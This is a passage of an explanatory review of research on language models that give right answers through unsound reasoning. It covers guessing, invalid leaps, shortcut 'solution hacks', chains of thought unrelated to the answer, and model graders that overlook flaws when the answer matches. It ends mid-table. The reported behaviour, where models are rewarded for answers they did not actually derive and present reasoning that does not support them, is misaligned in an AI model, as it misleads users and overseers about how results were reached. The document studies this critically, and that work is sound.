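Informed guessing is harder to exclude. One of the AIME questions describes a game played with tokens and asks how many starting numbers of tokens, up to 2024, allow the second player to win. The model's guesses included 1012 (about a half of 2024), 1350 (two thirds), 506 (a quarter), 1518 (three quarters) and 404 (a fifth). The right answer, 809, is about two fifths. A model that tried simple fractions of 2024 would have reached 809 without having seen the problem before.

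Training on final answers rewards a model for reaching the right answer, even if it got there without deriving it.

### Stronger models on chosen questions

The researchers also picked 32 questions on which Qwen3-4B had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but only through wrong reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 each attempted every question once, and people graded the results.

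| Model | Right answers | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These figures show that stronger models still made such mistakes, but not how often they did so in general. The researchers chose questions that a solver can get right by unsound steps, and left out every question that Qwen3-4B ever solved soundly. If GPT-5 reasoned soundly on all the other questions in a set of 1,000, its general rate would be about 0.4%, from four false positives. The models' rates are easier to compare with one another, because all four models faced the same questions. But o4-mini wrote very terse solutions, and the markers may have failed some of them because it didn't write down steps it had taken.

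One of the questions describes a triangle of numbers. Each row begins and ends with 1, and every other entry is one more than the sum of the two entries above it. The solver must find the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 found that the sums of rows 1 and 21 end in the same digit, and wrote without proof that the last digits repeat. They do repeat every 20 rows, but one match doesn't prove it. The sums of rows 2 and 4, which are 2 and 12, also end in the same digit, but the last digits don't repeat every two rows. The 20-row pattern is easy to prove from the formula for the sum of row n, which is 2ⁿ − n.

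### Rewarding the path

Mang and colleagues then changed the reward. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point marking scheme that gave credit for, for example, checking a condition before relying on it and connecting each step to the previous one. Gemini marked sample solutions using these schemes, and the researchers trained a small model to imitate its marks. They trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B on the small model's marks instead of on final answers.

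The table compares the two copies on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts per problem. Gemini judged the reasoning.

| Problems with at least one attempt that has | Trained on final answers | Trained on marks |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| The right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts | 26.7% | 62.6% |

By Gemini's count, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the new training led to longer solutions with more chances for error.

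One problem shows this change well. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model trained on final answers treated each of the three steps in a round as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because two rounds return any point to where it was. The model trained on marks derived this fact and used it correctly, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary check at the end. Both solutions count as false positives, although only the first has a flawed argument.

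The new training looks less effective by the PhD students' own count. They found 152 false positives among 403 right answers before the change and 153 among 457 after it, so the training added about 53 sound solutions but left the number of unsound ones almost unchanged. The false positive rate fell from 38% to 33%. That difference could easily be chance, and it is much smaller than the drop Uesato and colleagues got in 2022 from better feedback on school problems.

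There are two likely reasons why Gemini's figures are rosier. Its count of the kinds of error leaves out solutions that earned full marks under its own schemes, and a model trained to earn such marks probably wrote more of those. The AIME figures also depend on a huge number of attempts. Gemini accepted about 3% of the solutions that the students had rejected, which is a low error rate for a single solution. But if a problem has 30 unsound solutions with the right answer, and Gemini misjudges each of them independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

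1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

so some of the problems that count as soundly solved may not be.

### The case for final-answer training

Wen and colleagues argue that training on final answers improves reasoning even though nobody checks the steps. In the method they analyse, a model writes a group of solutions to one problem. Training then makes each solution more or less likely, depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

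Let p be the share of sound chains in the group, α the chance that a sound chain reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. The average reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

and the average push that each sort of chain receives is proportional to

sound: α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β)

unsound: β − μ = −p(α − β)

If sound chains succeed more often than unsound ones, α − β is positive, so training favours sound chains and discourages unsound ones. Suppose that 30% of the chains are sound, and that sound chains succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41, and the push is +0.49 for sound chains and −0.21 for unsound ones.

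But unsound chains vary in how often they reach the right answer. A chain that jumps to an answer the model already knows might be right 95% of the time. Training would then give it a push of +0.54, more than sound reasoning gets. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce wrong reasoning in cases like this.

Training also stops discouraging flawed solutions once every solution in a group has the right answer, because every reward then equals the group's average. This fits the paper's own training run. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those right answers still came with flawed reasoning. This is probably the simplest explanation of how flawed reasoning persists as accuracy rises.

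### CoT-Pass@k

Their experiments answer a complaint about final-answer training. Other researchers had found that if a model without this training makes enough attempts, it solves as many problems as the trained version, and had concluded that the training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues suspected that the untrained model was often just lucky. They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is right and a judge accepts the chain of thought. If a model makes n attempts and D of them pass both tests, the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a success is

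CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − D, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k things from n. Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of D.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version given final-answer training. The original caught up with the trained version on pass@k as the number of attempts grew. The trained version stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@k for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage on that measure was much less clear on two easier sets, and it had none on a set with many physics problems.

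The judge was a model with only 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked it about each chain several times and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. The comparison depends on whether a model this small can detect bad reasoning.

### What the judges missed

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (September 2026). They took 720 solutions with right answers, written by two small reasoning models, and made four copies of each with planted errors. Three judges read the originals and the copies under the rules of CoT-Pass@k. One was R1-distill, the judge Wen and colleagues had used, and the other two were larger.

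| Version of the solution | V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge, while changing the final answer had a large effect on the two bigger ones. When the same wrong answer also replaced the right one throughout the reasoning, these two judges accepted the solution more often, even though more of it was wrong. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. R1-distill accepted most wrong answers, whether or not the reasoning had been changed to match.

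The changed number is the weakest part of the test, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used it, and a reasonable reader might excuse one wrong digit in a very long chain as a slip. Deleting a quarter of a solution leaves a more serious gap, and the judges still accepted most of the solutions cut this way.

However, the judges' verdicts did depend on the reasoning. Qwen3.6 accepted about 62% of the right answers from Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024, and about 95% of those from newer small models. Something in the older models' reasoning led it to reject more of their answers, so the advantage that Wen and colleagues found for the trained version of Qwen2.5 may well be real.

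With 64 attempts, the average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k shrank from 19.7 points for older models to 4.1 for newer ones, so CoT-Pass@k adds very little for the newer models. The smaller gap would be good evidence that later models support their right answers with sound reasoning if the judges were reliable. But judges miss planted errors, so the gap could also have shrunk because the later models' mistakes are harder to see.

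### Reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem

Kambhampati and his colleagues avoided model judges by using mazes, where a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), they trained small models from scratch to find a path through a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a log of a search by A*, a standard algorithm, followed by the path. The log had an entry for every square A* considered. The trained models wrote such logs themselves. The checking program followed each log and rejected it if, for example, it went through a wall or led to a different path from the one the model gave.

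For comparison, the researchers trained other models on shuffled data, which paired each maze with the log of a different maze. Those logs had the right form but were useless for the mazes they came with.

| Training data | Test mazes | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, no logs | Same kind | 10.0% | – |
| Mazes without loops, own logs | Same kind | 79.9% | 97.7% |
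| Mazes without loops, other mazes' logs | Same kind | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls, own logs | Cave-like, unfamiliar | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| Random walls, other mazes' logs | Cave-like, unfamiliar | 95.4% | 0% |

The last column is a share of the correct paths, so the models with irrelevant logs have a false positive rate of 100%. These models did at least as well as the models with proper logs, and far better than the model with no logs.

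Writing a log may help simply because it lets the network do more computation before it outputs a path. A row of dots had not helped LaMDA, but it had not been trained with them. Consistency also seems to matter, since accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only a small share of the logs and recovered as that share approached 100%.

Even the models with proper logs had more false positives on harder mazes. In a separate experiment with less training data, 12% of correct paths had an invalid log on mazes about as hard as those in training, compared with 48% on the hardest mazes.

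The team then gave the models final-answer training, which rewarded correct paths and ignored the logs. For the model trained on random walls, accuracy on new mazes of the same kind rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. The share of those correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying the figures gives the share of all mazes that the model solved with a valid log:

before: 0.562 × 0.811 ≈ 46%

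after: 0.891 × 0.434 ≈ 39%

So the model gave many more right answers but fewer well-supported ones. This did not happen to the model trained on mazes without loops, whose logs stayed about 98% valid.

The fall is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' argument. Under the checker's rules, a valid log always ends in a correct path, so sound chains succeed more often than unsound ones and should have become more common. The formulas give the average effect of training on each kind of chain, but the same network produces all the chains, so an update that makes one more likely also changes the probabilities of the others.

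These models had under 400 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after training an existing language model, Qwen3 8B, on the same data. The experiments show that a rise in accuracy after final-answer training is not evidence that a model's steps are sounder. They don't show that large models' chains of thought are irrelevant to their answers. On school problems, for example, LaMDA's written steps did contribute to its answers.

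### Models as markers

If final answers are a poor guide to reasoning, it matters how well models can grade the reasoning itself. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was poor at detecting false positives and relied on people instead. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write an answer with a given kind of explanation and then judge what they had written. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the models' verdicts and the instructions was 0.79 when both the answer and the reason were supposed to be wrong, but only 0.58 when a right answer was supposed to have a wrong reason. GPT-5 scored about 0 in the second case. These scores don't measure grading alone, because a mismatch can also occur when a model fails to write a wrong reason as instructed.

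Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, isolated it by planting the flaws themselves. They started from school and competition problems with correct solutions and made 1,001 flawed solutions that kept the right answer. The flaws are of four kinds:

- In 258 cases, they removed a fact from the question, so the solution relies on a number that the question no longer gives.
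- In 228 cases, they deleted an essential step.
- In 259 cases, they put the steps in random order.
- In 256 cases, a language model wrote an argument that only asserts the answer in learned-sounding words.

The markers graded each solution from 0 to 3, with 3 for flawless work, so any grade below 3 for a flawed solution counted as a correct judgment. In the first version of the study, from May 2026, Sun and colleagues tested six leading models. All of them solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they correctly judged only 47.9% (GPT-5.4) to 78.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the flawed solutions. In a later version with nine models, the scores differ slightly and GPT-5.4 no longer has the lowest.

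| Marker | Flawed solutions marked down |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| People | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

When the answer was wrong as well, every model marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions.

The 195 people solved only 80.8% of the problems, far fewer than the models did, but they were better than most models at noticing a flaw behind a right answer. Two differences made the people look better in this comparison. They worked only on the easier school problems, where the models also did better than on competition problems. They were also harsher in general, marking down 17% of the sound solutions, whereas no model marked down more than 9.5%. Balanced accuracy, which accounts for this harshness, is about 79% for people, between 71% and 74% for GPT-5, and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5.

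All the models in the table graded the same solutions with the same instructions, so they can be compared directly with each other. Grading improved greatly from o1 to Claude Fable 5, though the best grader in the table still gave full marks to one flawed solution in six.

Models trained to judge steps were no better. The best one that Sun and colleagues tried caught 67.8% of the flawed solutions, and they suspect that the labels in its training data are part of the reason it missed the rest. To avoid paying people to label steps, developers often have a language model continue from each step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. The labels therefore still depend on the final answer, which judging steps was meant to replace as the standard. A strong model can fill a gap or clear up confused reasoning as it continues, so a bad step can get a good label.

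### Does the right answer mislead the marker?

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to an answer confirmation bias. In their view, a model often computes the answer, finds that it matches the solution's, and then excuses or overlooks flaws in the steps. In one solution, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile ride, one after 20 miles and one 15 miles before the end. The solution notes that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the correct distance between the stops, 25 miles, without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1's output identified the gap, suggested that the student had done the subtraction "internally", and described the omission as minor.

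A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its verdict, so the researchers also intervened in the computation of four models whose weights are public. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made a copy of each, raising the final answer by one (from 20 to 21, for example) and leaving the reasoning unchanged. They ran the model on the copy and recorded its activations (the numbers that pass through the network) at the position of the answer. Then they ran it on the original solution and replaced the activations at that position with the recorded ones. The text still ended in 20, but the model's internal representation of the answer came from 21.

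This procedure, called patching, changed the verdict from correct to incorrect in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Changing the answer in the text had about the same effect. The right answer was therefore one of the causes of the lenient verdicts.

The change in verdict does not show that the right answer made the model overlook the flaw. An unbiased marker who read every step carefully but missed the gap in Henry's ride would also accept the original solution and reject one that ends in 26 miles, because that answer is wrong. The change in the written explanations is better evidence. After patching, the models rationalised less and rejected the reasoning more often, but someone would still have to check whether these rejections cite the planted flaw or only the new answer. Sun and colleagues themselves say that the right answer is not the only cause, since the failure rate differs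 greatly between kinds of flaw.

### Are shuffled steps a fair flaw?

In one of the shuffled solutions, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days, and the question is how many hours are left for Friday. The solution first adds 22 and 11 to get 33 hours for Monday to Thursday, then subtracts that from 52 to get 19. It explains only afterwards that 22 is the total for the first three days and 11 is half of that. GPT-5.4 gave the solution full marks, with a comment that the order was "not ideal".

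Every line of that solution is true, and together the lines establish the answer. A reader can put them in order without adding anything, so by the definition of false positives used so far, the reasoning is sound but badly presented. However, the solution cannot be an accurate record of how the student reached the answer, because the first line uses numbers that come later.

GPT-5.4 still broke the grading rules it was given. Its instructions included an example of a shuffled solution graded 1 out of 3, and the human graders had the same example. The full marks it gave therefore show that it did not apply the grading rule, which matters to anyone who wants to use it as a grader, but they do not show that it mistook invalid reasoning for valid reasoning.

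Some of the other planted flaws are debatable too. Many teachers would forgive the missing subtraction in Henry's ride, and people's verdicts on missing steps were close to chance. In another problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution was supposed to be circular, but along with a lot of empty jargon, it says that 20 is the only number that adds up to 60 with its double. Sun and colleagues count it as a failure that GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks, but that statement is a correct check of the answer.

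A marker that accepted every shuffled solution and every one with a missing step, and caught all the rest, would score

(1001 − 259 − 228) / 1001 ≈ 51%

which is almost exactly GPT-5's result. GPT-5's actual mistakes need not have fallen that way, but its low score alone does not prove that it missed the plainer faults. A score of 25.2% does, so o1 must have accepted many solutions that relied on facts missing from the question or on bare assertion. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to about 166 flawed solutions, fewer than the 228 with a missing step, so all of its errors could in principle be cases on which competent people disagree.

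## Shortcuts on visual puzzles and hard science questions

A model can also reach a right answer by a method that works for the particular question but is not the one the question was meant to test. These shortcuts are harder to judge than a missing step or a wrong calculation, because some of them are valid.

### Grid puzzles and the rules behind them

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC puzzles, more than the average person. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether models get such scores by using the ideas the puzzles are about. They used ConceptARC, a simpler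 set with 480 test grids built around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to state their rule in words along with the finished grid. The researchers then sorted the rules. An intended rule uses the idea behind the puzzle. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't even fit the examples.

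In one puzzle, the grid is a row of colours and the answer is the middle colour. The text version represents each colour with an arbitrary number from 0 to 9. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. That gave the right answer, but the rule depends on how the colours are numbered. It works for a row that reads 2, 4, 7, because the middle number, 4, is also the second smallest. If the colours change so that the row reads 4, 2, 7, the middle number is 2, but the rule still returns 4.

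The table shows how often each solver got the grid right, and what kind of rule came with the right grids. All three models could run Python code. The human answers come from an earlier study that showed people the puzzles as pictures.

| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
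| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids it got right, compared with about 7% for people. Nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify, and excluding those raises their figure to 9%. The image rows for Claude and Gemini are based on only about 30 correct grids each.

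Most of the gap is in the column for unintended rules. These are not false positives in the usual sense, because a few examples always fit more than one rule, and a solver who finds an odd rule that fits them all has made no logical mistake. Only the last column covers reasoning that is plainly wrong, and there the models' rates in text are 6% to 9%, not far above the 4% or 5% for people.

An odd rule still matters if it fails on the next puzzle of the same kind. Beger and colleagues tested this on a small scale by replacing the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as & and %. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65%. They take this as a sign that the model had become too used to the digits, but the symbols may simply be harder for a model to read. Shuffling the digits would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the familiar format and break only the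 rules that depend on the order of the numbers.

The human participants never saw any digits, so they could not have used Claude's rule for the middle colour. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version. But they argue that other researchers had taken high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails however people would do on it.

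### What a stated rule can show

The model states the rule as part of its answer, so it may not have used that rule to find the grid. In text, the grid matched the stated rule in 92% to 98% of cases, so the rule is a reasonable guide to the model's reasoning, though a match doesn't prove the model used it.

Models also did not choose rules consistently. The researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, and a model's rules fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. A model that takes a shortcut on one attempt may use the intended idea on the next, so a single shortcut is weak evidence that the model lacks that idea.

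When the puzzles were presented as images, the models' final answers understated how often they had found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. It often misread the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Scoring only the grid would count many of these visual errors as reasoning errors.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder version of the test, with 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 ideas. Each puzzle has ten test grids, so a rule that works by accident has more chances to fail. The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models tested got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

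Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would occasional mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that knows the rule but has a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would complete all ten correctly only 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues did not grade stated rules, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They also left out the leading closed models.

### Unjustified leaps on Putnam problems

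In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students. All the problems had definite answers that are hard to guess. The researchers looked for right answers that depended on an obviously invalid step not acknowledged in the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, checked each step using eight questions, and one of the researchers reviewed every solution it flagged.

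| Model | Right answers | With an invalid leap | Rate | Flagged by a newer judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% | 34.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 114 | 5 | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 2 | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 115 | 1 | 0.9% | 16.5% |

The paper prints 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ. Those figures are 10/115 and 1/41, so the researchers seem to have swapped the two models' totals, and the table above uses the counts. (Elsewhere they give Qwen 72B 51 right answers, which would make its rate 19.6%.)

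In each pair, the reasoning model has the lower rate. It also solved many more problems, presumably including harder ones, which would tend to raise its rate. The comparison is therefore good evidence that reasoning models supported their answers better, at least for Claude and Qwen, since the DeepSeek figures come from only five cases in total.

The rates themselves are much less certain. The last column shows the rates when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the flagging, apparently without a review by hand. It flagged far more solutions from every model, though the reasoning models still did better. The first judge wrongly flagged 73 of 2,817 steps in genuine solutions to olympiad problems.

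One problem from 2024 asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It has one for n = 1, with a = 3, b = 2 and c = 3. Claude tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 up. The answer is right, but nothing in the solution supports it. A proof would start by dividing out any factor that a, b and c share. The equation then forces all three to be divisible by 3 when n = 2 and by 2 when n is larger, which contradicts their having no common factor.

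A second example is less clear. The task is to add up 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole numbers a, b and c that can be the sides of a triangle. Claude began with the sum over all positive whole numbers and wrote that 2 + 4 + 8 + … = −2. A sum of positive numbers that grows without limit cannot equal −2. But if we subtract the three kinds of non-triangle using the same rule, we get

−1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 17/21

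which is correct. This is no coincidence. If we replace the 2 with a small enough number x, every sum has a finite value and the calculation is valid. The formula it produces stays valid at x = 2, because the sum over triangles still has a finite value there. The step is false as written, and the markers were right to reject it, but the method can be repaired in a way that the first example cannot.

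Arcuschin and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise these leaps. In a separate chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called a step clearly illogical in all 13 of its own flawed solutions. It also did so in 40 of its other 56 solutions with right answers, so its verdict would be of little use in finding the flawed ones.

When they had Claude try the 13 problems twice more, 17 of the 26 new solutions contained a leap. Only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without a leap. Invalid leaps were common on these problems, but solutions containing them usually missed the right answer. Wen and colleagues expect final-answer training to favour sound reasoning when this is the case.

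### What counts as a solution hack

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the largest count of shortcuts and covers both science and mathematics. It defines a "solution hack" as a right answer for which the model, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning the question is meant to test with a shortcut that experts would not accept. A judge decides by asking whether the shortcut replaces the step being tested, whether it avoids the skill being tested, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate answer fits.

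Guessing a candidate and checking that it fits can count as a shortcut or as valid reasoning, depending on its role in the solution. One model, asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, recalled thallium sulphate, checked that it matched, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. Another model identified a different salt by first deriving an equation from the data, then trying iron and using the equation to exclude other metals. Ren and colleagues count the first solution as a hack and the second as clean.

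Some hacks are plainly unsound. Asked for a formula for the sequence 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, …, a model guessed that the nth term is n times some constant, rounded down. The tenth term is 16, so the constant had to be about 1.6, and the model chose the golden ratio, 1.618…. But the terms it had checked fit 1.6 equally well, because the two constants give the same first twelve terms. They first differ at the thirteenth, where 1.6 gives 20 and the golden ratio gives 21.

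The paper's main example is a problem that gives a 32-digit number and says it is the product of six consecutive primes, which the solver must find. The model calculated the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby to see which were prime, and multiplied runs of six until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the search replaces the number theory they expected, and because the model verified only that its candidate matched the product.

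For this problem, that check proves the answer. Every whole number has just one factorisation into primes, so if six primes multiply to the given number, no other set can. For example, suppose the product of three consecutive primes is 1001. The cube root of 1001 is about 10, and the nearby primes 7, 11 and 13 multiply to 1001, so they must be the three primes. Searching near the root is also reasonable, because the smallest prime must lie below it and the largest above. If the model did the arithmetic correctly, its solution passes the paper's third test, because the reasoning establishes the answer.

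A hack is therefore not always a false positive, and a clean solution can still contain errors. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker, which looks for errors and ignores strategy, on 226 right answers. It found no errors in 14.7% of the hacked answers and at least one in 53% of the clean ones. The checker is itself a model and may have been too strict, but looking for hacks is clearly different from looking for errors in the steps.

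### The experts and the judges

Ren and colleagues had experts label 300 solutions to hard questions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about a third each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field, and did not know an earlier automatic judge's verdicts. One expert labelled each solution and later rechecked the labels. The experts called 35.2% of the solutions hacks, but the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious ones, so this is not an estimate of how common hacking is.

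For the full study, the same three models judged the solutions by majority vote. When one of the three had written a solution, only the other two judged it, and both had to agree before it counted as a hack. The judges saw the question and the solution but not the correct answer.

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions. A judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on about 65%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.45, somewhat higher than the 0.34 between the two people who marked each school mathematics solution in 2022. Only one expert labelled each solution here, so the rate of agreement between experts is unknown.

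### More flags on harder questions

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook questions, 28.3% of those to contest questions, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam questions. These figures overstate the effect of difficulty, because only strong models answered the easy questions, while weak models also answered the other two sets. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. The rise is still large and appears in all three subjects.

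All of these figures are shares of all solutions, right or wrong, although the paper's definition requires a right answer. The figure closest to a false positive rate is the share of right answers that the panel flagged. The table gives this share for nine of the eleven models, with the contest questions and Humanity's Last Exam combined.

| Model | Right answers | Right and not flagged | Share of right answers flagged |
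|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 37.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 15.8% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

GPT-4.1, the oldest and weakest model, has the highest share at 44.1%, but that is probably only 15 of its 34 right answers. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%.

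GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2 in one sense of "overcome" but not the other. It gave more than twice as many right answers without a flagged shortcut, but the share of its right answers that the panel flagged was no lower. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5.5, because two of the three judges were enough to flag its solutions. GPT-5.2 was on the panel and did not judge its own solutions, so both remaining judges had to agree to flag one.

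### Are the rates lower bounds?

The panel wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 solutions that the experts had called clean (17%), and missed 40 of the 103 that they had called hacks (39%). Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds because the misses outnumber the false alarms. That is true of the labelled sample, but whether it holds elsewhere depends on how common hacking is. If the true share of hacks is h, the panel will flag

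0.61h + 0.17(1 − h)

of the solutions. Setting this equal to h gives the point at which the two kinds of error balance:

h = 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.39) ≈ 30%

The panel undercounts hacks only if their true share is above about 30%. Below that, clean solutions are so common that false alarms outnumber misses. Solving the formula for h gives an estimate of the true share from the reported one.

| Reported rate | Estimate if the error rates stay the same |
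|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's right answers, 44.1% | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 37.4% | 46% |
| Contest questions, 28.3% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5's right answers, 21.0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers, 8.2% | Below zero |
| Easy questions, 2.2% | Below zero |

The impossible results in the last two rows show that the panel's error rates vary. A panel that wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions on every set of questions could not report a rate as low as 2.2%. False alarms must be much rarer on easy questions, where a clean solution is easier to recognise. The error rates probably also differ between right and wrong answers, because a right answer can mislead model graders into accepting bad reasoning. The estimates in the other rows are therefore rough too.

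The labelled sample may also have exaggerated how common false alarms are, because the researchers filled it with solutions that an earlier judge had found suspicious. In an appendix, they correct for this using how often the experts confirmed that judge's flags and how often the experts found hacks in solutions it had passed. For the three strongest models, the correction raises the estimates from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics, and from 21% to 38% in chemistry, which supports the researchers' claim that the true rates are higher.

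But the correction covers all solutions, not just those with right answers, and it assumes constant error rates. In mathematics, the experts found hacks in 14% of the solutions that the earlier judge had passed. The same correction would give easy questions a rate of at least 14% even if the judge had flagged nothing. The reported rates are therefore probably too low on the hardest questions, but the data don't show whether they are too low or too high for the right answers of the better models.

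### Older and newer versions

Ren and colleagues gave 289 of the questions to successive versions of three model families to see whether shortcuts become rarer. For each family, one judge from outside it marked all the versions, so the figures are comparable within a row but not across rows.

| Family | Versions | Share of all solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
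| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

GPT and Gemini used fewer shortcuts and answered more questions correctly with each version. The debate over GPT-3 lacked this kind of retest, in which every version faced the same questions and the judge looked at the reasoning. Claude Opus improved through 4.7, but 4.8 used more shortcuts and gave fewer right answers. Ren and colleagues report that every judge they tried found the same reversal.

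The figures include wrong answers, so they do not show how well each version supported its right answers. The larger set of questions allows that comparison for the last two versions of Claude Opus.

| Out of all solutions | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
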